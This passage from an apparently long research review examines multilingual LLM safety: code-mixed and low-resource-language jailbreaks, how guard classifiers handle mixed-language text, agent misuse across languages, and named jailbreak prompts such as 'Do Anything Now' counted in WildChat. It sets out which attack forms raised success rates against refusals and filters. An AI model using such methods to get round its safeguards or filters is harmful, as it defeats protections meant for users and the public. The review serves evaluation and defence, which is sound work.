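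As an invented example, suppose that a log has a million messages in Latin letters and the identifier selects 10,000 as possible romanised Hindi. Native speakers read 1,000 of these and find 15 harmful requests. They also read 5,000 of the other 990,000 messages and find none. The estimate is

10,000 × 15 ÷ 1,000 + 990,000 × 0 ÷ 5,000 = 150

Finding none in 5,000 messages shows, with 95% confidence, only that the true share is below about 3 in 5,000, so there could still be nearly 600 more among the 990,000. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the messages that the identifier did not select. Researchers could reduce it by making the identifier less strict, or by searching the remaining messages for common Hindi words such as "kya" ("what") and "nahi" ("not") and having people read more of those that match.

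They would need to repeat this for each language, because tools for Indian languages would not find romanised Russian, Arabic or Chinese. They would also need to report how many users the requests came from. A small count for Hindi or Bengali in WildChat would be weak evidence that such requests are rare elsewhere, because few of its users seem to have been in India.

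## Mixed-language messages as ordinary speech and as an attack

When bilingual people mix languages in a message to a chatbot, they usually combine two, while the best-known test of mixed-language attacks combines about eight. Chatbots and filters mostly do worse on mixed-language test prompts than on plain English, but nobody appears to have measured how they handle harmful mixed-language requests that bilingual users wrote for their own purposes.

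### How bilingual users write to chatbots

*OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) examined 335 Korean–English conversations from the larger WildChat release and found two recurring patterns. Some users insert words from one language into a sentence in the other. Others give an instruction in one language about text in the other, for example by pasting an English draft and asking in Korean for edits.

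The paper illustrates insertion with "What is the reason for doing a 워밍업 세트 before the main 운동?", where the Korean words mean "warm-up set" and "exercise". The question comes from WildChat, but the user wrote it in one language and GPT-4o turned it into a mixed-language version.

Users specified the language they wanted for the answer in only 45 of the 335 conversations (13%), and many of those were translation requests. In the rest, the chatbot had to infer it. Someone who asks in Korean what an English article means presumably wants a Korean answer, but someone who asks in Korean for help improving an English email wants the revised email in English.

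Oh and colleagues built a test from these patterns and asked native speakers which language they would expect the reply to be in. Five models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered in the expected language for 61% to 86% of the sentences with inserted words. Most of the errors were Korean answers to English sentences. When an English sentence contained Korean nouns, GPT-5.1 answered in English only 24% of the time. All five models almost always used the right language when the prompt named it.

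The models' choice of language seemed to depend on superficial cues. They were more likely to answer in Korean if more of the message was in Korean letters or if its last word was Korean. This could distort safety tests, since a single Korean word may change the language of the answer and therefore how reliably a classifier judges it.

Switching languages between messages may be more common than mixing them within a message. Bush, Minnaar and colleagues asked 42 university students in Curaçao and Aruba to hold two five-minute conversations with a chatbot (*Beyond Bilingual*, 2026). Many people there use Dutch, English, Spanish and the local creole, Papiamentu, in daily life. Only 13 of the students' 479 messages (2.7%) contained more than one language, and most of these combined English with one other language. One student wrote in Papiamentu but used the Dutch term for the education inspectorate.

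Depending on the topic and the model, 28% to 67% of the students changed language between messages at least once. Papiamentu and Spanish made up 15% of messages about university and 24% of those about local food and culture, but the difference was not statistically significant across the whole group.

Mixing is probably more common elsewhere, since the chatbot always opened in English and the students' messages averaged only 6 to 11 words. Churina and colleagues found far more mixing in the private chats of Singapore students, and people may mix less with a chatbot than with friends. Two thirds of the students in Curaçao and Aruba preferred to use English with AI, while most preferred Papiamentu with family.

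When a user switches from English to Papiamentu for a personal question, a filter that checks each message separately can't use the earlier English messages. In WildChat, such a switch could happen only in the roughly 41% of conversations that Zhao and colleagues found to have more than one turn.

### How test mixtures differ from natural ones

The main test set for mixed-language attacks is CSRT, short for code-switching red-teaming. Yoo and colleagues gave GPT-4o all ten language versions of each MultiJail prompt and asked it to combine them into one query. The 315 resulting queries contain an average of 7.8 languages each. English makes up 21% of the tokens, and each of the other languages makes up between 7.5% and 10.4%.

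*Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues, 2026) summarises the grammatical limits that linguists have proposed for natural mixing. Under the equivalence constraint, people switch only where the word order of both languages matches. Spanish usually puts an adjective after its noun, for example, so "the white casa" breaks the Spanish order. Under the free morpheme constraint, people don't switch between a word's root and an ending that can't stand alone. Test designers can tell a model to follow such limits, or they can use a mechanical rule such as replacing every noun.

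| | Natural mixing | CSRT |
|---|---|---|
| Languages in a message | Usually two, often including English | 7.8 on average |
| Grammar | One language supplies the frame, or each passage keeps its own | No language dominates |
| Where switches fall | Often around a noun phrase, or between an instruction and a text | Between words throughout the query |
| Writer | A bilingual person | GPT-4o, from ten parallel versions |

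A query in eight languages switches language at least seven times, while an English sentence with one Korean noun phrase in the middle switches twice. Yoo and colleagues argue that naturalness matters less here because code-switching is inherently incomplete. But a model that handles natural mixing well could still fail on a sentence that changes language every few words.

Yoo and colleagues' two-language attacks also beat single-language ones and are closer to ordinary speech. But they cover all 45 possible pairs of ten languages. Only 9 of those pairs include English, and some of the others, such as Javanese and Italian, are languages few people ever mix.

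### Attack success on CSRT

The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, for six of the ten models that Yoo and colleagues tested. The last column shows how often the model gave a relevant response to mixed queries, counting refusals as relevant.

| Model | English | Javanese | CSRT | CSRT queries understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 15.4 | 19.0 | 29.5 | 65.4 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 21.0 | 26.0 | 67.2 |
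| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.3 | 8.9 | 3.2 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.3 | 28.6 | 33.6 | 78.1 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 20.5 | 41.1 | 46.7 | 85.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.1 | 37.2 | 43.2 | 70.2 |

CSRT queries succeeded 1.9 to 2.5 times as often as the English originals. These results don't match the paper's headline figure of 46.7% more successful attacks than in English, which is the same number as Qwen's success rate on CSRT.

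Prompts written entirely in Javanese also produced much of the increase over English. Qwen's rate rose by 21 percentage points from English to Javanese, and CSRT raised it only 6 points further. For Claude, CSRT worked less well than Javanese. GPT-3.5 was the only model for which mixing languages raised the rate much more than Javanese alone did. Yoo and colleagues suggest that Claude's low rates may reflect training on the source prompts, many of which came from Anthropic.

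The English baseline is also odd. Of GPT-3.5's English answers, 98.8% contained a refusal, yet 15.4% counted as successful attacks, so at least 14% must have done both. If only answers without a refusal counted as successes, the English rate would be at most 1.2%, and mixing languages might multiply it by far more than two.

Misunderstanding could also hide part of the effect, because GPT-3.5 failed to understand about a third of the mixed queries. If a model must understand a request to give harmful help, GPT-3.5 gave such help for 45% of the mixed queries it understood (29.5 ÷ 65.4), compared with 16% in English. Mixing also reduced the share of harmless general-knowledge questions to which GPT-4o gave relevant answers, from 99% in English to 83%.

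The wording of the translations mattered too. When a language model instead of people translated the prompts before mixing them, GPT-3.5 understood more of the queries (79%) and gave harmful answers less often (23%). Yoo and colleagues suspect that the human translators used more slang and so made the harm less obvious. They ran these tests in May and June 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

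### Guard models on mixed text

Kumar and colleagues tested eleven classifiers on CSRT and on Aegis, an English safety dataset that another team had translated and turned into mixed-language text. The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for five of the classifiers.

| Classifier | CSRT prompts in English | CSRT, mixed | Aegis, English | Aegis, translated | Aegis, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD Judge | 91.2 | 50.0 | 83.0 | 42.5 | 74.1 |
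| OpenAI omni-moderation | 82.8 | 74.2 | 73.3 | 63.8 | 68.1 |
| Google moderation | 83.1 | 82.2 | 74.5 | 73.6 | 72.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.7 | 79.8 | 67.4 | 62.2 | 66.9 |
| PolyGuard (Qwen2.5) | 94.1 | 88.6 | 87.9 | 83.0 | 85.1 |

Nearly all the classifiers did worse on CSRT than on the English prompts, though Google's lost only one point and Llama Guard 3 stayed level. DuoGuard appears to have dropped from 89 to 53. Its reported scores show a slight improvement, but two of them seem to be in each other's columns.

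On Aegis, every classifier except Google's scored higher on the mixed version than on the fully translated one. MD Judge, which learned mostly from English data, recovered 32 of the 40 points it had lost to translation. Mixed text probably helps because it keeps some English words that a mainly English classifier can recognise, but this is a guess, since Kumar and colleagues do not report how much English the mixed Aegis prompts contain. If it is right, a bilingual user who inserts Hindi nouns into an English sentence may get better protection than one who writes only in Hindi.

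Nearly all the CSRT prompts are harmful, so almost any flag is correct, and F1 can be converted to recall as for MultiJail. MD Judge's recall fell from about 84% in English to 33% on the mixed queries, and omni-moderation's from 71% to 59%. CSRT has too few harmless prompts to measure false alarms, so a classifier that flagged every mixed message would get a nearly perfect score. Llama Guard 3's steady result could come partly from flagging mixed messages whether or not they are harmful, since it also flagged many harmless prompts in romanised Bengali.

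### The claim that harmful words lose weight

In *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) argue that these failures happen because harmful words influence a model less in a mixed-language sentence, so the model doesn't detect that the request is harmful.

Their mixtures are closer to natural speech than CSRT's. In each, one of ten languages supplies the grammar and about 60% of the content, and English supplies the rest. Many of the questions invite prejudice, such as what damage immigrants do. On the 814 questions without local references, mixing raised the average attack success rate from 9% to 68% for Phi (4B), from 18% to 72% for Mistral 7B and from 28% to 49% for Llama 3.1 8B. All three are small models, and GPT-4o was the only judge. The Hindi and Bengali examples are also written in Latin letters,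 so romanisation could explain part of the effect in those languages.

To measure a word's influence, the researchers used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each input word contributed to the model's output. They ranked the words in each prompt and calculated

loss of influence = 1 ÷ (rank in English) − 1 ÷ (rank in the mixed version)

A word's influence score drops by 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.1, when it falls from second to tenth place. In prompts that the models answered safely in English but harmfully when code-mixed, words such as "disgusting" and "parasites" lost a lot of influence. Where both answers were safe or both were harmful, influence changed little.

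This pattern fits the explanation, but it would also appear if the different answer caused the change in influence, because the method measures a word's influence on the answer the model gave. A refusal that objects to a prejudiced statement naturally depends on the prejudiced words, whereas an answer that complies depends more on the rest of the question.

The researchers' own experiment tests the explanation better and mostly counts against it. They translated only some of the words in the English questions and asked Mistral for a mixed-language answer. If harmful words lose their influence in another language, translating the most toxic ones should have made attacks succeed about as often as full mixing did. Instead, attacks in Bengali succeeded 64% of the time with full mixing, 28% with the most toxic word translated and 18% with two translated. The Spanish figures were 76%, 51% and 39%.

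Translating more neutral words had a much larger effect, with an average success rate of about 64% across languages, compared with 72% for full mixing. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that the context of the toxic words therefore matters more than the words themselves, but still conclude that models fail because safety-critical words lose prominence.

Both results are hard to interpret. Translating a toxic word can remove the harm from the question. In one example, "psychopaths" became a Bengali word for mad people, and the sentence no longer made grammatical sense. The high rate with neutral words could also come from the request for a mixed-language answer. The researchers don't report how Mistral responded to that request when the question was entirely in English, so the effect of mixing languages in the question can't be separated from the effect of mixing them in the answer. Their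 data supports the claim that mixing weakened refusals in these models more strongly than it supports any explanation of why.

### The cost of treating mixing as suspicious

A company could block mixed-language messages or send them for extra checks. Either measure would mostly affect harmless users, even if harmful messages were much more likely than harmless ones to mix languages.

Suppose that 1% of a million messages are harmful, and that users mix languages in 3% of harmless messages and 15% of harmful ones. A rule that blocks every mixed-language message would block 1,500 harmful messages and 29,700 harmless ones, so 95% of the blocked messages would be harmless. It would also miss the 8,500 harmful messages written in a single language. Bush and colleagues warn that a system which treats a change of language as an error would disrupt normal behaviour.

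A filter can also penalise bilingual people even if it has no rule against mixing languages. Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) provide some of the few figures on this in *Going PLACES*. They asked students in Ghana, Nigeria and India to write prompts that would make image generators produce harmful pictures. In the prompts that mixed languages, they replaced the non-English parts with English and compared the decisions of two text filters. The percentages below are shares of the mixed-language prompts.

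| Filter | Flagged in both versions | Flagged only in English | Flagged only when mixed | Flagged in neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 3.33 | 2.13 | 1.57 | 92.97 |
| Perspective | 15.66 | 5.27 | 4.97 | 74.10 |

Of the prompts that ShieldGemma flagged in English, 39% got past it when written in mixed language. For Perspective, the figure was 25%. Both filters also flagged some prompts only in their mixed form. For example, one filter flagged a request for a picture of a man holding "igiya", the Hausa word for rope, but accepted the same request with the English word.

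Perspective flagged 20.9% of the English versions and 20.6% of the mixed ones. These rates are close because the errors in the two directions nearly cancel out, so comparing only the rates would make it look as if mixing makes no difference. Flagging a prompt if either version looks harmful would catch more, but it would raise Perspective's flag rate to 25.9%.

These are not false positive rates, because nobody labelled the text of each prompt as harmful or harmless. The students had submitted every prompt because of the images it produced. Some changes could also come from faulty translation. The rope example is clearly a mistake, but the table can't show how many of the others are.

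*LionGuard 2* shows that a filter can learn to handle mixed-language text. The Singapore government's technology agency built this classifier mainly from 20,333 comments on local forums. Trained only on local comments, the classifier had an average F1 of 80.3, compared with 45.3 when trained only on public English datasets. Adding machine-translated Malay and Tamil to the training data lowered its scores on Tamil. Singlish often includes Chinese and Malay words, and the final training data contains non-English words only where they occur in natural Singlish. The classifier still scored at least 78 on Chinese and Malay tests.

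The results are F1 scores with no separate false positive rate, but they do limit how many flags could be wrong. Recall can't exceed 1, so

precision ≥ F1 ÷ (2 − F1)

On one Singlish test, LionGuard 2 had an F1 of 0.881, so at most 21% of its flags were wrong. OpenAI's service scored 0.640, so up to 53% of its flags could have been wrong. The true shares may be much lower, because missed harm also reduces F1. Harmful messages are rarer in live traffic, so a larger share of flags would probably be wrong there.

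### Natural mixing as an attack, and a fair test

Attackers can copy natural mixing, and bilingual attackers already write that way. This is a good reason to test natural mixtures and not to trust a message merely because it reads like ordinary speech. A filter could stop most CSRT queries by flagging any message with five or more languages, which would affect few bilingual people apart from those comparing translations or pasting multilingual documents. An attacker would then switch to two languages, and the filter would have to judge what the message asks for.

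A request to translate or improve a harmful passage in another language also looks like a common harmless task. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit content.

A fair test would start with mixed messages that bilingual people wrote for their own purposes, both harmful and harmless. It would include inserted words, instructions about text in another language, and changes of language between messages. Bilingual writers would then produce several versions of each message with the same meaning:

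- one entirely in each of the two languages;
- one with the original mixture but with the switches moved to ungrammatical places;
- one that mixes many languages, as CSRT does.

The script should stay the same wherever possible, so that the effects of romanisation aren't mistaken for effects of mixing. The prompt should also specify the language of the answer.

Evaluators should compare the failure rate on the mixed version with the higher of the two single-language rates, not only with the English rate. If a model gives harmful answers to 5% of requests in English, 15% in Hindi and 12% in a mixture of the two, its weakness is in Hindi and mixing adds nothing. If the mixed rate is 25% instead, mixing itself causes failures. If the rate is higher for the ungrammatical version than for the original, artificial mixtures overstate the problem for ordinary users.

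Harmless messages need as much attention as harmful ones. If researchers compared separate samples, they would need about 590 harmless mixed-language messages and 590 harmless single-language ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false positives from 2% to 5%. Bilingual readers, not a classifier or another model, should decide which messages and answers are harmful.

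## Whether jailbreaks in low-resource languages match real use

Tests of low-resource jailbreaks imitate an attacker who uses a translation tool, but nobody appears to have counted such attacks in WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M. Simply translating a harmful request probably works less well as a jailbreak on newer commercial models than it did on GPT-4 in 2023. Weak refusals in these languages still matter because they also affect speakers who aren't attempting a jailbreak.

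### The 2023 results

Two papers from October 2023 drew attention to the problem. Deng and colleagues sent the MultiJail translations to two OpenAI models without any jailbreak text. They translated the answers into English with Google Translate and used GPT-4 to judge them. They defined low-resource languages as those that make up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, and high-resource languages as those that make up more than 1%. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers.

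| Model | English | High-resource average | Medium-resource average | Low-resource average | Bengali | Swahili | Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.63 | 4.34 | 11.32 | 14.92 | 28.25 | 7.94 | 8.57 |
| GPT-4 | 0.95 | 3.60 | 4.13 | 10.16 | 12.70 | 6.35 | 11.43 |

ChatGPT gave unsafe answers 3.4 times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones, and GPT-4 did so 2.8 times as often. Much of ChatGPT's gap comes from Bengali. Without it, ChatGPT's average rate of unsafe answers in low-resource languages would be 8.3%, lower than the medium-resource average. GPT-4's low-resource average would fall only to 8.9%.

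Adding an English jailbreak text raised ChatGPT's rate of unsafe answers far more than changing the language did. With the text added, the rate rose from under 1% to 72% in English, and from 10% to 81% on average in the other nine languages. It was then slightly lower in low-resource languages (79%) than in high-resource ones (82%).

For their GPT-4 paper, Yong and colleagues translated 520 harmful instructions into 12 languages. People labelled GPT-4's answers, marking an answer "unclear" if it was neither harmful help nor a refusal. For example, GPT-4 sometimes just translated the instruction into English.

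| Prompt | Complied (%) | Refused (%) | Unclear (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 99.04 | 0.00 |
| English with a popular jailbreak text | 55.77 | 43.64 | 0.59 |
| Bengali | 13.27 | 80.77 | 5.96 |
| Zulu | 53.08 | 17.12 | 29.80 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.08 | 45.19 | 11.73 |
| Hmong | 28.85 | 4.62 | 66.53 |
| Guarani | 15.96 | 18.27 | 65.77 |

The paper's best-known figure, a 79% success rate, counts an instruction as a success if GPT-4 complied in at least one of the last four languages. The average for a single language was 35%. If success in each language were independent of success in the others, the chance that at least one of the four attempts worked would be

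1 − (0.469 × 0.569 × 0.712 × 0.840) ≈ 0.84

so having four attempts is enough to explain the rise from 35% to 79%. An attacker can make all four, but someone who speaks only Zulu has one, and the relevant figure for that person is 53%.

The popular English jailbreak text worked slightly more often than Zulu did, and Yong and colleagues found that it produced more detailed answers. So even in 2023, an attacker who knew that text would have gained little by using Zulu instead, at least until OpenAI blocked the text.

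The two papers also define "low-resource" differently. Deng and colleagues put Bengali in the low-resource group, while Yong and colleagues put it in the middle one. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to Bengali prompts at nearly the same rate in both studies (12.7% and 13.3%). The ratio between groups therefore depends partly on which languages the researchers put in each.

### Single translated requests and long conversations

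In May 2026, Marx and Dunaiski published a test of seven commercial models in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. The models, all more than a year old by then, included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. The researchers translated MultiJail's prompts with Google Translate and kept the 47 with the best translations.

When these prompts were sent as single messages, only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, at 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Every model gave harmful answers least often in English. The differences between languages were not statistically significant, but with 47 prompts the test could easily have missed a modest gap.

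Marx and Dunaiski conclude that safety training has improved, but their Swahili figures don't show a decline. They compare those figures with an 83.49% rate from Deng and colleagues, which is for prompts with a jailbreak text attached. Without that text, ChatGPT's rate in Swahili was 7.94%.

Zulu provides better evidence. GPT-4 complied with 53% of the Zulu instructions in 2023, while none of the seven newer models exceeded 17.4%. The prompts were different, but the two sets were about equally hard for GPT-4 in English and in Bengali, so the decline in Zulu is probably real. However, selecting the best translations may have left simpler requests that are easier to recognise as harmful.

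Long conversations worked much better. Marx and Dunaiski took 55 conversations from a collection of English conversations in which people had got harmful answers from a chatbot. They first replayed machine translations of the users' messages to all seven models. Native speakers then pursued the same goals with three of the models, adapting their messages to the replies. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

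| | English | Afrikaans | Swahili | Zulu | Xhosa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed messages | 72.7 | 69.4 | 62.3 | 49.1 | 45.7 |
| Human testers | 88.1 | 89.4 | 63.3 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

These rates are much higher than ordinary attempts would achieve, because the collection contains only jailbreaks that had already worked. The selection also favours English, because they had worked in English.

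Marx and Dunaiski attribute the human testers' better results mainly to better translation. But the success rate in English, which needed no translation, rose by 15 points, compared with 12 to 13 points in Zulu and Xhosa. The testers' ability to respond to the model's replies could explain most of these gains. Individual skill also clearly mattered, since success rates for the three Zulu testers ranged from 29% to 79%.

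### Refusals by small open models

*Minionese*, released in July 2026, seems to contradict the finding that plain translation rarely works. It tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 385 harmful prompts in 18 languages, using four versions of each prompt: translated, mixed with English, converted to another script, and repeatedly machine-translated.

Plain translation succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B about 8% of the time on average in high-resource languages, compared with 97% in Zulu, 98% in Scots Gaelic and 100% in Yoruba. Across the five languages with the least training text, its average success rate was nearly 80% against Llama, about 55% against Qwen2.5 7B and about 35% against Aya Expanse 8B.

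However, the researchers counted any answer that was not a refusal as a success. Their filter for incoherent answers checked features such as language and length, not whether the model had answered the question. By this rule, the 2023 jailbreak success rates for GPT-4 would have been 83% instead of 53% in Zulu, 82% instead of 16% in Guarani, and 95% instead of 29% in Hmong. A small model that misunderstands a Yoruba request and produces harmless text about something else would also count as jailbroken.

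The study's analysis of the models' internal activity makes misunderstanding more plausible for some languages. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from this activity whether a prompt was harmful. The probes did well for languages such as Hindi and Turkish, so the models had information about the harm even when they failed to refuse. For Yoruba and Zulu, the probes did little better than chance in the models' later layers. A model that can't distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in Yoruba may not understand the language well enough to give dangerous help.

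The romanised results need the same caution. Llama's rate in Hindi rose from 15% in the usual script to 99% in Latin letters, and Aya's in Korean from 14% to 98%. In Bengali, where Kabir and colleagues counted only answers that complied, most models' rates rose by just 3 to 9 points. Qwen's rate in Yoruba fell from 75% to 0% after conversion to Latin letters, but Yoruba already uses them, so such a large change is hard to attribute to the script.

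### AI agents in seven languages

An AI agent can use tools to send messages or publish posts, for example, so it can carry out a harmful task as well as describe it. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents are easier to misuse in other languages, using 44 harmful tasks, each worded in four ways. An automated attacker could try up to ten strategies per prompt and send up to ten messages per strategy, adjusting them after each reply.

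They report hazard ratios. Each ratio compares the chance that the next strategy succeeds, given that all earlier ones have failed, with the same chance in English. A ratio of 1.5 means the chance is about one and a half times as high as in English. The table shows 95% confidence intervals.

| Language | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.73–1.38 | 0.84–1.29 | 0.76–1.20 |
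| French | 0.84–1.53 | 1.04–1.64 | 0.95–1.44 |
| Ukrainian | 0.83–1.65 | 1.11–1.79 | 0.73–1.16 |
| Hindi | 0.98–1.95 | 0.94–1.58 | 0.62–0.98 |
| Urdu | 0.79–1.47 | 1.18–2.08 | 0.80–1.35 |
| Telugu | 0.87–1.69 | 0.72–1.37 | 0.44–0.74 |

Five of the 18 intervals exclude 1, whereas chance alone would produce about one such interval. Gemini was easier to misuse in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English, while Qwen was harder to misuse in Hindi and Telugu. French has plenty of training text and Telugu has much less, so the results don't follow the 2023 pattern. GPT-5.1 shows no clear differences, but its intervals are wide and all centre on 1 or above, so its risk could still be moderately higher outside English.

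The models did about equally well on harmless tasks in all seven languages, so lower ability doesn't seem to explain these results. Qwen's low rate in Telugu may be an exception, since Talokar and colleagues found that it often used the tools for a harmful task but did not get output that achieved the attacker's goal. They also had people check samples of the automated judgments and found them highly accurate. But the study includes no language as poorly resourced as Zulu or Guarani, so it can't show that the largest gaps from 2023 have closed.

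A separate filter's effect varied across languages much more than the models' own refusals did. Adding OpenAI's omni-moderation to Qwen3-Next reduced its score for completing harmful tasks by 12.5% in English, 17.2% in French, 7.1% in Urdu and only 2.4% in Telugu. A system prompt with safety instructions reduced the score by 33% to 41%, depending on the language. A company that relies mainly on such a filter could therefore protect Telugu speakers less than English speakers, even if its model refuses equally well in both languages.

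### Refusal figures in recent system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on September 1, reports safety results for single harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of them without a system prompt, as when developers' software reaches it directly, and to 99.53% with the instructions used on claude.ai.

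Both figures combine all seven languages, but they still limit how bad any one language could be. If each language had the same number of prompts, the worst case would be that all the failures occurred in one:

claude.ai: 7 × (100 − 99.53) ≈ 3.3%

no system prompt: 7 × (100 − 94.67) ≈ 37%

On claude.ai, then, no language could have had a failure rate much above 3%. Without the system prompt, failure rates could have differed widely between languages without this showing in the average. Anthropic grades these answers strictly, and it counted some as failures because they gave procedural detail, even though they discouraged drug use.

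*Section 8*, a web summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), reports that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had an overall harmless rate of 97.84%, with minimal differences between the same seven languages. None of the seven is low-resource by the usual definitions. These results are good evidence about Hindi or Russian requests to Claude, but they don't show how it responds in Swahili or Zulu.

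### The jailbreaks people copied into WildChat

The jailbreaks researchers have counted in real traffic look quite different from these tests. Zhao and colleagues found that many jailbreak prompts in WildChat were exact copies of texts circulating online, and they list the seven most prominent.

| Name | Uses | Users | Uses per user | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 | 61.82 |
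| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 | 15.83 |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 | 68.34 |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 | 65.91 |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7.3 | 60.78 |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 4.9 | 38.42 |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6.1 | 71.16 |

The seven texts appear 9,845 times, in about 0.4% of the log's turns. At most 1,297 users sent them, or 0.6% of everyone in the log, and fewer if some users sent more than one of the texts. A few hundred people sent most of the copies.

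The success rate is the share of replies that OpenAI's moderation service or Detoxify flagged. This measure suits prompts for erotica, which seem to be common among the seven prompts. The low rate for "Do Anything Now" may mean that the models usually refused, or that people used it for requests whose answers contain no toxic language.

Jailbreak tests in low-resource languages cover different subjects from real traffic. Yong and colleagues had the most success with instructions about terrorism, financial manipulation and misinformation. In WildChat, nearly nine in ten of the user turns that OpenAI's service flagged were sexual. The tests might therefore be a poor guide to typical jailbreaks in WildChat but a reasonable guide to rare, more dangerous ones.

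### Whether rare attacks can be ignored

It may be tempting to conclude that the problem is unimportant because real users seem to prefer copied English texts to translation into Zulu. That conclusion depends on four premises:

- Low-resource jailbreaks are rare in the chat logs.
- If they are rare in the logs, they are also rare on today's chatbots.
- Rare attacks do little damage.
- Weak refusals in these languages matter only when someone attacks.

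No published count shows that low-resource jailbreaks are rare in the logs. Zhao and colleagues looked for prominent jailbreak texts and don't break their table down by language. A harmful request translated into Zulu contains no such text, so their table would omit it. Searching by language tag and moderation label would also miss many cases, because Lingua can't identify some languages, such as Scots Gaelic, and classifiers often have low recall in languages with little training text. These attacks are probably still uncommon, since the logs seem to contain few messages in any low-resource language.

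Even an accurate count might not apply to today's chatbots. LMSYS-Chat-1M ends two months before the first of the two papers that publicised the method, and almost half the period covered by WildChat's one-million release also predates them. WildChat's users often copied jailbreaks found online, so use of a method probably depends on how widely it has circulated. People planning a serious crime may also have avoided a site that told them it would publish their conversations. On the other hand, newer models seem to be better at resisting harmful requests that have simply been translated, so attackers now have less reason to try this.

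Finding no jailbreaks in low-resource languages in a million conversations wouldn't rule out rare attacks. The true rate could still be as high as about 3 per million, the upper 95% confidence limit. On a service with a billion conversations a month, that would be up to about 3,000 attacks a month.

Rare attacks can still do most of the damage, because harms differ so much in severity. But an attacker who would have succeeded in English anyway does no extra damage by using another language. The extra damage is roughly

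number of attackers × increase in their chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 20 people a year seek help with a very serious crime, and 50% of them would get it using only English. If also trying other languages raises this to 60%, two more people get help. If it stays at 50%, no additional people get help, however often attackers use other languages.

In 2023, switching from English to another language could greatly increase the rate of unsafe answers. Deng and colleagues found that, with a jailbreak text added, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 28% of MultiJail's prompts in English. For 79% of the prompts, it gave an unsafe answer in at least one of the nine other languages. Some of that rise comes from having nine attempts instead of one. Newer results suggest a smaller advantage. Marx and Dunaiski's human testers succeeded in 88% of English conversations, so switching languages could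 raise the success rate only slightly against those models. It could help more against models that better resist long English conversations.

The premise that only attacks matter is the weakest of the four. A Bengali speaker who asks a harmful question in Bengali has not chosen the language to get around a refusal. At the 2023 rates, 1,000 people who each asked ChatGPT one question like those in MultiJail would have received about 6 unsafe answers in English and 283 in Bengali. A chat log with few Bengali speakers would contain few of these answers, but each speaker's risk would be just as high.

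That estimate depends on translated red-team prompts, and real questions could produce a higher or lower rate. Yong and colleagues suggested in 2023 that researchers test natural inputs from speakers of low-resource languages. Prompts from Marx and Dunaiski's native speakers are closer to natural inputs than machine translations are, but the researchers assigned the speakers harmful goals. The results are therefore better evidence about a skilled Zulu-speaking attacker than about someone who asks a chatbot for help in Zulu.
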